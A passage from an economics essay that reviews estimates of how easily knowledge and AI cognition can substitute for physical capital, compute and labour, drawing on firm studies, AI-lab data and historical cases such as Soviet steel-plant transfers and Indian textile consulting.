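This makes the word "complementary" ambiguous. Hosono and colleagues call the two kinds of capital complementary if cheaper intangible capital leads a firm to use more tangible capital. This holds when c is zero and σ is 1, and even when c is slightly negative and σ is above 1. The two kinds of capital in an industry can therefore be complementary by this definition even if there is no limit to how far knowledge can replace physical capital.

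They applied the method to about 334,000 observations of Japanese firms with at least 50 employees between 2000 and 2013, and estimated c separately for each industry. It was positive in some industries and negative in others. Special industrial machinery had one of the highest values, at 0.045, while motor vehicles and computers were towards the low end. A single σ for all manufacturing may therefore hide large differences between the industries that would matter in a contest to produce drones or ships.

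Hosono and colleagues also found that when a firm's intangible capital grew by 10 percent, its tangible capital typically shrank by about 3 percent, even in industries where the two were complementary. They suspect that firms with limited access to loans had to choose between the two, although the decline could also reflect substitution. In most industries the effect was larger among small firms, which supports the explanation based on access to loans.

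Thum-Thysen and colleagues studied 15 European countries from 1995 to 2015 and found a clearly positive c, which implies σ below 1. The finding weakens when they separate intangibles included in the national accounts from those left out. Tangible capital then has almost no interaction with software and research, and the strong interaction is between the two groups of intangibles.

They also had to drop the squares of each kind of capital from the equation, because all the terms were too closely correlated to estimate separately. Without the squares, c can be positive simply because countries with more of both kinds of capital are more productive than a Cobb-Douglas function predicts. Hosono and colleagues' equation also has no squares.

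Thum-Thysen and colleagues used 42,669 observations from a survey of firms in the EU and Britain from 2016 to 2019. When they entered tangible and intangible investment separately in the equation, the interaction between the two was indistinguishable from zero, as it would be if σ were 1. Investment in machinery interacted positively with research but negatively with software and training.

The negative results are weak evidence that software replaces machines, because they come from a single year's investment rather than from stocks. A mill that buys a new saw this year and the software for it next year would appear to treat them as alternatives. Thum-Thysen and colleagues raise this possibility for research and training, and stress that their results are correlations.

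### When labour is the other input

More studies compare software or computing with labour. Jerbashian estimates a production function for nine European countries between 1996 and 2020. It first combines computing and communications equipment with intellectual property, which includes software and research. The σ between these two is below 1, as one would expect of computers and programs. The function then combines this bundle with labour, with σ above 1, and combines the result with traditional capital, with σ below 1.

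The last of these elasticities is between traditional capital and the whole mixture of labour, computing and intellectual property, although it is usually described as one between traditional capital and labour. This brings it close to the elasticity between knowledge and machines. However, labour earns 92 percent of the mixture's income, so the estimate mostly reflects how easily workers and traditional capital substitute for each other. The function assumes that software can replace a rolling mill as easily as a worker can.

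Sangmin Aum and Yongseok Shin reached a different result with firm-level data from South Korea, finding a σ of about 0.6 between equipment and labour and about 1.6 between software and labour. As Jerbashian explains, their function first combines labour with equipment, then adds software. The 1.6 therefore also applies between software and equipment, which implies that software could replace equipment without limit, whereas Jerbashian's function implies a limit. Both implications depend on the order in which the functions combine the inputs.

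These studies show how software affects workers. Jerbashian calculates that most of the fall in labour's share of income would not have happened without progress and investment in computing and intellectual property. This suggests that the inner elasticity, between human and machine thinking, was already above 1 before modern AI. The result doesn't show how much steel a fixed set of machines can make when thinking is plentiful.

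The overall elasticity between labour and capital is less certain. In a 2024 draft, Jerbashian derived a value above 1 from the estimates for the separate types of capital, but in the 2026 version it is below 1.

Danial Lashkari, Arthur Bauer and Jocelyn Boussard come somewhat closer to the question in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (2024). They compared information technology, meaning hardware and software, with all other inputs combined in French firms. Larger firms devote more of their spending to information technology, perhaps because it helps managers coordinate a big organisation. The study accounts for this to avoid mistaking an effect of size for a response to prices. The estimated σ is below 1. The other inputs include both machines and workers, so the estimate is partly relevant to machines, but it can't show how much of the difficulty of substitution comes from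 each.

### Nordhaus's test

William Nordhaus proposed a way to judge σ without estimating a production function. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether cheaper computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit. In his model, such acceleration requires σ between information and conventional inputs to be above 1.

The test compares changes in an input's relative price with changes in its share of spending. Suppose the price of information falls by 10 percent relative to other inputs. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more information relative to other inputs, so relative spending on it falls by about 5 percent. If σ is 1.5, they use about 15 percent more, and relative spending rises by about 5 percent. So an input that keeps getting cheaper while its share of spending grows is likely to be a gross substitute for the rest.

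Nordhaus also looked for other signs of approaching acceleration, such as faster productivity growth. Two of his seven tests were positive, because capital's share of income and information capital's share of the total capital stock were both rising. Even if those trends continued, he put the turning point a century or more away.

The averages in Jerbashian's data allow a more recent version of the test for nine European countries:

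| Type of capital | Yearly change in relative price | Yearly growth of stock | Share of income, 1996 | Share of income, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communications equipment | −4.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Intellectual property | −0.3% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Traditional capital | 0.1% | 1.6% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

The stock of computing equipment did not grow fast enough to offset its falling price. Relative to traditional capital, its price fell by 4.7 percentage points a year, while its stock grew only 3.3 points a year faster. If nothing but prices had changed, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two would be about 0.7. Jones and Tonetti report that American businesses' spending share on computers has fallen since the late 1990s, which also suggests that σ is below 1.

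Intellectual property seems to pass Nordhaus's test because its share of income rose, but its price hardly fell. The same calculation would give a σ of 4.5, which is not credible, so the measured fall in price cannot explain most of the growth. New uses for software are one likely explanation. Another is that prices are mismeasured. Statisticians value much in-house software by what programmers earn, so its official price may not fall at all even if programmers become twice as productive. Nordhaus's test is therefore least reliable for intellectual property, the input that most resembles AI.

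Both of his positive indicators have moved a little further in the same direction. Jones and Tonetti's accounts show that capital's share of income in American private business was well above its long-run average by 2023. In the European data, computing equipment and intellectual property together rose only from 5.0 to 5.4 percent of the value of the capital stock between 1996 and 2020, and the increase came entirely from intellectual property. Neither change is good evidence that σ between knowledge and machines is above 1. Capital's share can rise because software replaces workers, and the stock of software may grow only because people find new uses for it.

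### The estimates side by side

Only Velic's study and the Italian study estimate σ between intangible and physical capital. The Italian estimates are above 1, but the method probably overstates σ. Velic's estimate is 0.06 or 1.27, depending on the order in which the production function combines the inputs, and the 1.27 partly reflects shops and offices. The interaction terms fall on both sides of 1. For moderate changes in knowledge, a reasonable range for σ is 0.7 to 1.3, which extends slightly higher than the range for skilled work. The lower half is more plausible for factories. But measurement errors in the stocks tend to pull estimates towards 1, so the true value could be above or below this range.

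In the table, "yes" marks a comparison of intangible capital with physical capital, and "partly" marks a comparison in which either type is combined with labour.

| Source | Pair | Place and period | Method | σ | Direct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bontempi and Mairesse | Intangible and tangible capital | Italian manufacturers, 1982–1999 | CES function for capital | 1.1 to infinity | Yes |
| Hosono and colleagues | Intangible and tangible capital | Japanese firms, 2000–2013 | Interaction term by industry | Above 1 in some industries, below in others | Yes, sign only |
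| Thum-Thysen and colleagues | Intangible and tangible capital | 15 European countries, 1995–2015 | Interaction term | Below 1 | Yes, sign only |
| Thum-Thysen and colleagues | Software and machinery | Firms in the EU and Britain, 2016–2019 | Interaction of yearly investment | Above 1 | Yes, sign only |
| Thum-Thysen and colleagues | Research and machinery | Firms in the EU and Britain, 2016–2019 | Interaction of yearly investment | Below 1 | Yes, sign only |
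| Velic | Tangible capital and a mix of intangibles and skilled labour | 25 advanced economies, 1995–2015 | Normalised nested CES | 1.27 | Partly |
| Velic | Intangibles and a mix of tangible capital and skilled labour | 25 advanced economies, 1995–2015 | Normalised nested CES | 0.06 | Partly |
| Jerbashian | Traditional capital and a mix of labour, computing and intellectual property | Nine European countries, 1996–2020 | Normalised nested CES | Below 1 | Partly |
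| Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard | Information technology and all other inputs | French firms, 1990s and 2000s | CES that allows for firm size | Below 1 | Partly |
| Velic | Intangibles and skilled labour | 25 advanced economies, 1995–2015 | Normalised nested CES | 0.29 | No |
| Jerbashian | Labour and a mix of computing and intellectual property | Nine European countries, 1996–2020 | Normalised nested CES | Above 1 | No |
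| Aum and Shin | Software and labour | South Korean firms, to 2018 | Nested CES, first-order conditions | 1.6 | No |
| Aum and Shin | Equipment and labour | South Korean firms, to 2018 | Nested CES, first-order conditions | 0.6 | No |

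## Reading the estimates for researchers, laboratories and computing power

The estimates so far concern knowledge that a firm already has or can hire. Research, which produces new knowledge, also needs physical capital. When the pipe mill's engineers look for a faster cooling method, they use a test furnace, measuring instruments and time on the production line. The elasticity of substitution between their thinking and this equipment affects how fast they find new methods. Some of those methods raise B, the productivity of the machines the mill already has. Raising B is the leader's best way to make up for a shortage of factories.

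A ceiling limits output in the mill, but in a laboratory it limits the number of new methods per year, and methods accumulate. A laboratory limited to four times its old pace still completes twenty years' worth of work in five. A low σ therefore delays new methods but doesn't rule them out.

### Researchers and research capital

Most models of economic growth assume that researchers are the only input to research. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added research capital as a second input and estimated σ between the two for the United States from 1968 to 2019. They built the capital stock from past research spending, depreciated at 15 percent a year. They counted people in scientific, technical and related occupations as research labour, and measured output by the number of new patent applications. Patent applications grew by 3.2 percent a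 year, research capital by 3.4 percent and research labour by 2.1 percent.

They then fitted a normalised CES function together with the first-order condition for relative spending on the two inputs. Nobody has reliable figures for capital's share of research income, so they set it at one third in one of their two preferred versions, which gave a σ of 0.79. In the other, they estimated the share at 0.42 and σ at 0.76. Both values of σ are clearly below 1.

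These values depend on an assumption about technology. In the preferred versions, the productivity of research capital follows a wave, falling until the early 1980s, rising while laboratories were adopting computers, and levelling off in the 2000s. Versions with simpler assumptions gave elasticities of 0.74, 0.84, 0.99 and 2.53, none of which differs from 1 at the usual level of significance. The wave fits the data far better, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a curve that flexible may also fit changes that a different σ would explain.

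Other measures of output give similar or lower values. When Growiec and colleagues used productivity growth instead of patents, their best-fitting versions gave a σ of about 0.6. With widely cited patents, σ was between 0.5 and 0.8. Patents are a crude measure of ideas, but *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* gives them some support. It studies patenting by all American firms over 46 years and finds a fairly stable link between patents and growth.

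I would worry more about the word "capital".

Growiec and colleagues describe research capital as laboratory equipment, from researchers' computers to the Large Hadron Collider. But their spending figures come from the national accounts. As *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries* explains, these accounts treat research spending, which includes researchers' pay, as investment in knowledge and count machinery and buildings separately. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is therefore largely between today's researchers and the accumulated results of earlier research, and is much weaker evidence on substitution between researchers and physical equipment such as furnaces. Growiec and colleagues also simplify the price of research capital to the real interest rate plus 15 percent, so it doesn't fall when laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

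In a US Census Bureau working paper, *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, Ekerdt (2024) found that non-labour inputs to research grew much faster than the research workforce and accounted for at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. This share comes from growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of each input by its weight, so it does not by itself show that σ is low. A separate estimate in the paper does favour complementarity.

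The two papers disagree about which input is scarce. In Ekerdt's account, it is researchers, whose slow growth holds back ideas if σ is below 1. Growiec and colleagues conclude that it is research capital, which they estimate became about 1.3 to 1.6 percent less productive each year while researchers became 1.1 percent more productive. Without that estimated decline, capital would have grown slightly faster than effective labour. A country with abundant AI would gain much more from using it in research if Ekerdt is right than if Growiec and colleagues are.

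Even the estimates of Growiec and colleagues allow large gains. With research capital fixed, ten times the cognition would multiply the yearly number of patents by 3.1 to 3.9, and a hundred times would multiply it by 6.5 to 11. However much cognition increased, the number of patents could not grow more than 16-fold under the lower estimate or 67-fold under the higher one.

### Computing power in AI research

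AI research also affects the two rivals by determining how much cognition the leader will have. Its main physical input is computing hardware, or compute, which researchers use to run experiments such as training a small model to test a new design. Once AI systems can do this research themselves, each improvement in algorithms lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress might then accelerate without any new hardware. People who study this possibility call it a software intelligence explosion.

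Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this depends on σ. In their model, algorithms of quality Q improve at the rate

θ × Q^φ × F^λ

F is a CES combination of research compute and cognitive labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how the quality of existing algorithms affects the discovery of better ones, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once. With compute fixed and γ as its weight in F, an explosion requires the following:

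| σ between compute and labour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data for estimating σ are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and the price of compute from rental rates for chips. The baseline regression works like the comparison of the two pipe mills, with compute per employee in place of machines per hour of labour. It gives a σ of 2.58.

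Their alternative model assumes that researchers must test a new method at close to the size of the largest current AI models. The relevant input is the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This model gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for fixed proportions.

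The results differ because chips became much cheaper while models became much bigger. Compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion than the price of labour relative to compute, which makes compute look like an easy substitute for labour. But the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and wages fell as a share of spending. Laboratories therefore spent a growing share on compute as experiments became more expensive relative to labour, so they appear to have no good replacement for those experiments.

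The baseline estimate of σ, 2.58, is probably too high. Laboratories bought more compute partly because they had found that bigger models work better, but the regression attributes those extra purchases to prices. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the baseline model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, yet doing so lowered it to −0.10.

The alternative estimate has a worse problem because there were no yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the estimate does not reflect how laboratories changed their experiments. Training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of σ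 depends only on whether laboratories had fewer employees when wages were relatively high. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one rather than one to three, though the two sources may classify some runs differently. An error in the ratio would cancel out of the regression only if it stayed constant over the decade.

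In further tests, the alternative estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The baseline estimate fell to 1.49 for the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 when chip prices were calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the original baseline estimate is above 1 and 0.89 is below it. The margin of error for 0.89 does include 1.

### The dispute over extrapolation

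With so little direct evidence, people on both sides argue from other sources. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a σ of 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that at this value, a software-driven acceleration would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. It concedes that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, where σ could be 1 or more.

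Epoch AI adds that software libraries and AI tools have already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding research up. This suggests that research tasks complement one another. It is weaker evidence that compute limits research, since the remaining bottleneck may have been other kinds of thinking.

Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the ceiling formula to calculate how much faster AI software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited cognition but no more compute. He gives compute and cognition equal weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, which lowers the maximum speeds considerably:

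| σ | Maximum speed, compute weight 1/2 | Maximum speed, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, because unlimited researchers of superhuman ability could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones and optimise every piece of software. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If compute has a weight of two thirds, maximum speeds of 10 and 30 require σ values of 0.85 and 0.89 respectively.

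This reasoning derives σ from a guess about the maximum speed, so it adds no data. AI researchers may still find the speed easier to judge than the elasticity. A sceptic could instead keep σ at 0.7 and accept a low maximum, which Davidson considers worth exploring.

Several of Davidson's other objections apply to any use of old estimates in a takeoff. One is that the data cover only small changes in the mix of inputs. Another is that they show the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to imagine that all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

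He also argues that σ is higher in the long run, and close to 1, because firms invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think fast might do this in days or weeks. The evidence on capital and labour gives only limited support for a long-run σ close to 1, since even long-run estimates are mostly below 0.9. Adapting in days or weeks is plausible for software, because a laboratory can reorganise its experiments without building anything.

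Davidson's argument about how much computing power experiments need seems stronger. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model this doesn't help, because the frontier moves up by the same factor. But Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. Laboratories can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. That is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, unless researchers were the scarcer input for most of the decade.

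It is still uncertain whether small experiments can replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at frontier scale. Many improvements therefore help mainly in large models, and tests on small models could miss them. But researchers may have found these improvements because they were working with ever larger models. If compute were fixed, they might look for other kinds.

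Even a σ of exactly 1 might not be enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill measure the returns to research by how much software efficiency rises when all research inputs double, and an explosion requires efficiency to more than double. If σ is 1 and two thirds of the input is compute that doesn't grow, the effective returns fall to a third of their estimated value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below the threshold. Research may also be hard to divide among millions of AI workers and recombine. Phil Trammell examines this limit in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page.

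### What the 2026 data add

Whitfill and Wu co-authored Cunningham and colleagues' review, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. The review also reports OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

By Nordhaus's test, such a rise in the share of an input that is getting cheaper might suggest that σ between AI thinking and experiments is above 1. But the share began very low, and AI had only recently become good enough to do the work. Much of the growth probably came from replacing or assisting human programmers, which concerns the inner elasticity, not σ. The same chips can run either AI researchers or experiments, so how laboratories divide spending between the two could eventually be good evidence about σ, but they have not published those figures.

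Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised experiments in which teams receive different amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on researchers and compute, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1, and by 46 percent if it is 2. Few managers could tell these apart. But with ten times the researchers, effort would be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as high.

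Their rough calibration suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. For the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent, but the gain since early 2025 was at most about 9 percent per point. They expect this gain to be rising. Other new models do not address experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, assumes that research tasks are complements but leaves the allocation of compute to experiments for later work.

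For AI research, a range of 0.7 to 1 for σ includes both Epoch AI's borrowed figure and Davidson's preferred range. It reflects opinion more than measurement, and the data do not rule out higher or lower values.

### From chips to test rigs

The model of redistribution by Growiec and colleagues counts computing hardware and robots as physical capital, so it gives them the same elasticity of substitution with cognition as ordinary equipment. In research, though, chips are probably easier to replace with cognition than other equipment is.

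A laboratory can move a chip from one experiment to another within minutes, but it can't use a rig that bursts steel pipe to test a drone engine. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for the next experiment, but a better theory of cooling doesn't make a furnace heat up faster, and a fatigue test that requires a million bends can't be done with fewer. Davidson argues that manufacturing has no clear equivalent of running smaller experiments, and that optimising every part of a washing machine factory would yield much smaller gains than similar work in AI.

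This contrast is somewhat overstated for industrial research. A pilot plant is a small-scale experiment, and engineers routinely test samples before they interrupt production. The pipe mill's engineers could simulate thousands of cooling patterns, try twenty on short pieces of pipe and test only the best two on the production line. A leader with plenty of chips could run far more simulations, so computing power would replace some of the test equipment. But the last trials would still need a real line, and the simulations' accuracy would depend on the measurements used to build them.

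Laboratory research also requires physical work. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks in the official job description of medical scientists. The others included preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Where AI lacks robots to do this work, laboratory staff are another fixed input, so the weight on cognition should be smaller than researchers' share of spending suggests.

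σ is probably lower for research on industrial methods than for AI research. The estimates of Growiec and colleagues are the closest available, but they don't isolate physical equipment, and they go as low as about 0.5. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems reasonable, with low confidence. If research capital has a weight of one third, ten times as much cognition would make such research 2.5 to 4 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it 3 to 11 times as fast.

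A rough calculation shows what this could mean for B. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration for private business, the productivity of machines within their tasks doubles in 17 years. Epoch AI estimates that research accounts for about half of the American productivity growth not explained by added capital and labour. If research accounts for the same share of machines' productivity growth, ten times the cognition would shorten the doubling time to 7–10 years, and a hundred times would shorten it to 3–9 years. Both ranges assume that the new methods work on existing machines and that further improvements do not become harder to find.

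## Checking against cases where know-how or machines changed alone

Those doubling times for B depend on a formula and on elasticities that economists mostly inferred from small price changes. In a few historical cases, one input changed sharply while the other stayed roughly the same, so economists could observe the effect on output directly. The observed effects also include capital-augmenting improvements, which an estimate of σ leaves out.

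These cases rarely yield a value for σ itself. For small changes, the CES function reduces to

% change in Y ≈ α × (% change in B + % change in K) + (1 − α) × % change in C

and σ drops out. The effect of losing a few machines or a few engineers therefore shows how much weight each input carries, not how easily one replaces the other. σ matters only when the change is large, or when some plants receive both inputs and others receive one.

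### Scholars and buildings

Nazi Germany dismissed many of its scientists, and bombing in the Second World War later destroyed university buildings. Some German and Austrian science departments lost mainly people and others mainly buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found that a 10 percent loss of human capital lowered a department's scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for a 10 percent loss of physical capital. Departments later recovered from the physical losses, but the effect of losing human capital persisted in the long run.

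If the effects scale up in proportion, a tenth of a department's human capital mattered about as much in the short run as four tenths of its physical capital. With only these two inputs, that four-to-one ratio implies a weight of 0.2 on physical capital. The estimates for industrial research in the previous section used one third. With a weight of 0.2, ten times the cognition would make such research 3.6 to 5.6 times as fast, rather than 2.5 to 4 times.

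That is probably too generous for research today. Many of the dismissed scientists were exceptional, so losing them did more damage than losing the same number of typical scientists would have. A theorist could also work in another building, but specialised equipment is harder to do without. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less, and the drop persisted.

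The difference in persistence is also weak evidence about σ, because universities could rebuild a lecture hall within a few years but could not easily find another scientist of the same quality.

### Machines with and without training

Between 1952 and 1958, the United States took Italian managers on training trips to American firms and supplied other Italian companies with advanced machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded some firms that would have taken part. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) uses these excluded firms as a comparison group, drawing on a list of 6,065 eligible firms in five regions. Firms that sent managers to America performed better for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off.

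Training and machines were complementary, meaning that firms gained more from having both than the separate gains would predict. When a study measures gains in percentages, this implies a σ below 1, for the same reason that a positive interaction term does. This is one of the few results here that provide direct evidence about σ, although management training is only one kind of knowledge.

The size of the gain is less certain. Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* reports that participating firms in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy claimed the program had raised their productivity by 5 to 10 percent a year. There was no comparison group, and the firms may have wanted to please their sponsors. Gridium, a software company, puts the benefit at 3.3 percent a year in its summary of the Italian study, *Training from the 1950s worth 3.3% a year*.

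China provides a sharper test in the same industry as the pipe mill. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to equip 304 new Chinese steel plants and to send experts, usually for three years, to train the plants' engineers, supervisors and technicians. Fires, floods and a shortage of translators delayed many deliveries. When the alliance broke down in 1960, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept their old Chinese equipment.

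Three of the plants were meant to be copies of the same Soviet blast furnace plant. Baotou received both the furnace and the training. Tangshan received the furnace, but the experts had to go home before reaching the plant. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. A researcher who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control at Baotou, while workers at Tangshan copied Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapped an enormous amount of steel.

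Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed all 304 plants for four decades. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, staff and trends. Afterwards, output changed as follows:

| Years after the transfer | Machines only, compared with neither | Machines and training, compared with machines only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no significant gain | +7.9% |
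| 7 | +12.0% | |
| 20 | fading, then not significant | +19.1% |
| 40 | not significant | +48.7% |

The gain in output from a full set of the best Soviet machinery peaked at 12 percent. Training raised output by two thirds as much within two years, and by considerably more than 12 percent by year 20.

The later figures cover a period when the machines changed too. Trained and untrained plants had similar amounts of capital for the first ten years. After that, the trained plants replaced their Soviet equipment with modern machinery as it became obsolete, while the others fell behind. Giorcelli and Li adjust for capital and still find productivity 46 percent higher after 40 years, but that adjustment depends on valuing very different machines. The gain of 7.9 percent after two years is the most relevant to a leader whose factories hardly change.

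No plant received training alone, so the comparison can't show what Soviet know-how would have done for the old Chinese furnaces. The plants also had state output targets and little reason to cut costs, and managers might have exaggerated their results. Large-scale falsification is less likely because Giorcelli and Li used internal reports, which other members of the industry checked, and measured output in tons that customers received.

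### Twelve years with one furnace

No outsider brought new know-how to the steel mill in Hendel and Spiegel (2014), in *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity*. It melted scrap in an electric furnace and cast it into billets, which are bars for further rolling. It made the same product around the clock from 1997 to 2008, with a furnace of the same size. Its output still almost doubled:

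| | 1997 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time running | 78% | 96% | +22.5% |
| Batches per full day of running | 17.3 | 23.7 | +37% |
| Tons per batch | 23.6 | 26.9 | +13.9% |
| Tons per day | 321 | 613 | +91% |

Hendel and Spiegel describe the technology as close to fixed proportions, since the furnace can melt only so much scrap in one batch. Knowledge still raised the mill's output by raising B, which increases output at any σ. An economist who estimated σ from the mill's response to prices would probably find a value near zero, and might wrongly conclude that more knowledge could not raise its output.

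The capital was mostly fixed, but over the period the owner spent about $25 million on the melt shop, equal to 3 percent of the value of the billets, and replaced two transformers. Hendel and Spiegel looked for jumps in output after each shutdown for such work. They attributed 15 percent of the total gain to investment and another 18 percent to changes in a bonus scheme that paid whole shifts for producing more tons per hour. They identified no cause for the remaining two thirds, about 195 tons a day.

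The managers' explanation was constant experimentation. A thicker heat-resistant lining lasts for more batches but leaves less room for scrap. A longer electric arc melts the scrap faster but wears out the lining. Loading more scrap produces more steel per batch but can break an electrode and stop the furnace. The best compromise differs even between mills with identical equipment, so each has to find its own. This mill could experiment on about 7,000 batches a year. Simple repetition was probably not the cause, because output did not rise with accumulated production once Hendel and Spiegel allowed for a time trend.

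The method may understate how much investment contributed. If a new transformer raises output only after months of adjustment, its benefit looks like gradual improvement instead of a jump. The mill also hired 18 people in 2004, when it had 85 employees, though mostly to relieve a crew working heavy overtime. Value added, which subtracts materials and energy at constant prices, rose by 64 percent rather than 91, so the mill must have used more of these inputs per ton.

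By the middle of 2001 output had reached about 468 tons a day, 46 percent above its 1997 level, and none of that increase came from the identified investments. About four fifths of the unexplained gain had occurred by then. From 2001 on, new equipment and the bonus scheme account for most of the growth.

Economists call productivity growth without much investment the Horndal effect, after a Swedish steel works whose productivity rose by 2 percent a year from 1935 to 1950. Hendel and Spiegel list several other cases. Heathrow airport handled 14 percent more flights in the 1990s with the same runways, after experts had said there was no room for more. India's largest rail mill raised its output per shift by 28 percent between 2000 and 2003, and more than half of the increase came from training.

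American shipyards built ships faster and faster during the Second World War, and economists long attributed this to learning. In 2001, Peter Thompson showed that a large part of the gain came from massive investment that earlier studies had not measured, and that ships built faster were more likely to suffer hull fractures.

### Management advice in Indian textile plants

A randomised trial avoids most of these doubts about causes. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* describes one in which researchers offered free consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai in 2008. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in 28 plants belonging to 17 firms. They then spent four more months in the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms, introducing practices such as recording defects daily, maintaining machines on a schedule and paying bonuses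 for performance.

Output rose by 9.4 percent. Productivity rose more, by 16.6 percent within a year, because the plants also needed less labour and inventory for each unit of cloth. The comparison plants had received the diagnosis too, so the full effect of the advice was probably somewhat larger.

The gain was very large relative to the thinking that went into it. Each treated plant received about 75 days of consulting, less than 0.2 percent of the days its roughly 160 employees worked in a year. If consulting were just more cognition, the formula for small changes would predict that output would rise by about 0.1 percent. The consultants raised output far more because they brought the results of decades of other people's thinking. Hours of thought are therefore a poor measure of C when the thinkers already know the answer.

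The advice was also cheap compared with machines. The average firm had $13 million in assets, or about $8 million per plant, so expanding a plant by 9.4 percent would have cost roughly $740,000. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the consulting would have cost about $250,000 at normal rates, and it raised yearly profits by about $325,000.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants after nine years for *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still clearly better managed than the others. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that looms per employee had risen by 26.7 percent. In an earlier version of the follow-up, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) found more looms and fewer workers, but neither change was statistically significant. In any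 case, more looms per worker means the know-how had replaced workers rather than looms.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* that treated firms opened more plants than the others within three years. As in China, part of the long-run benefit of know-how was that it led to more machines.

### AI in existing factories

These cases all concern human know-how. The largest body of evidence on AI in factories comes from US Census Bureau surveys, and the first results showed losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much plants used AI in 2021 for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and scheduling. Generative AI had not yet reached most firms, so the systems were mostly machine vision and other forms of prediction. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that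 only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI.

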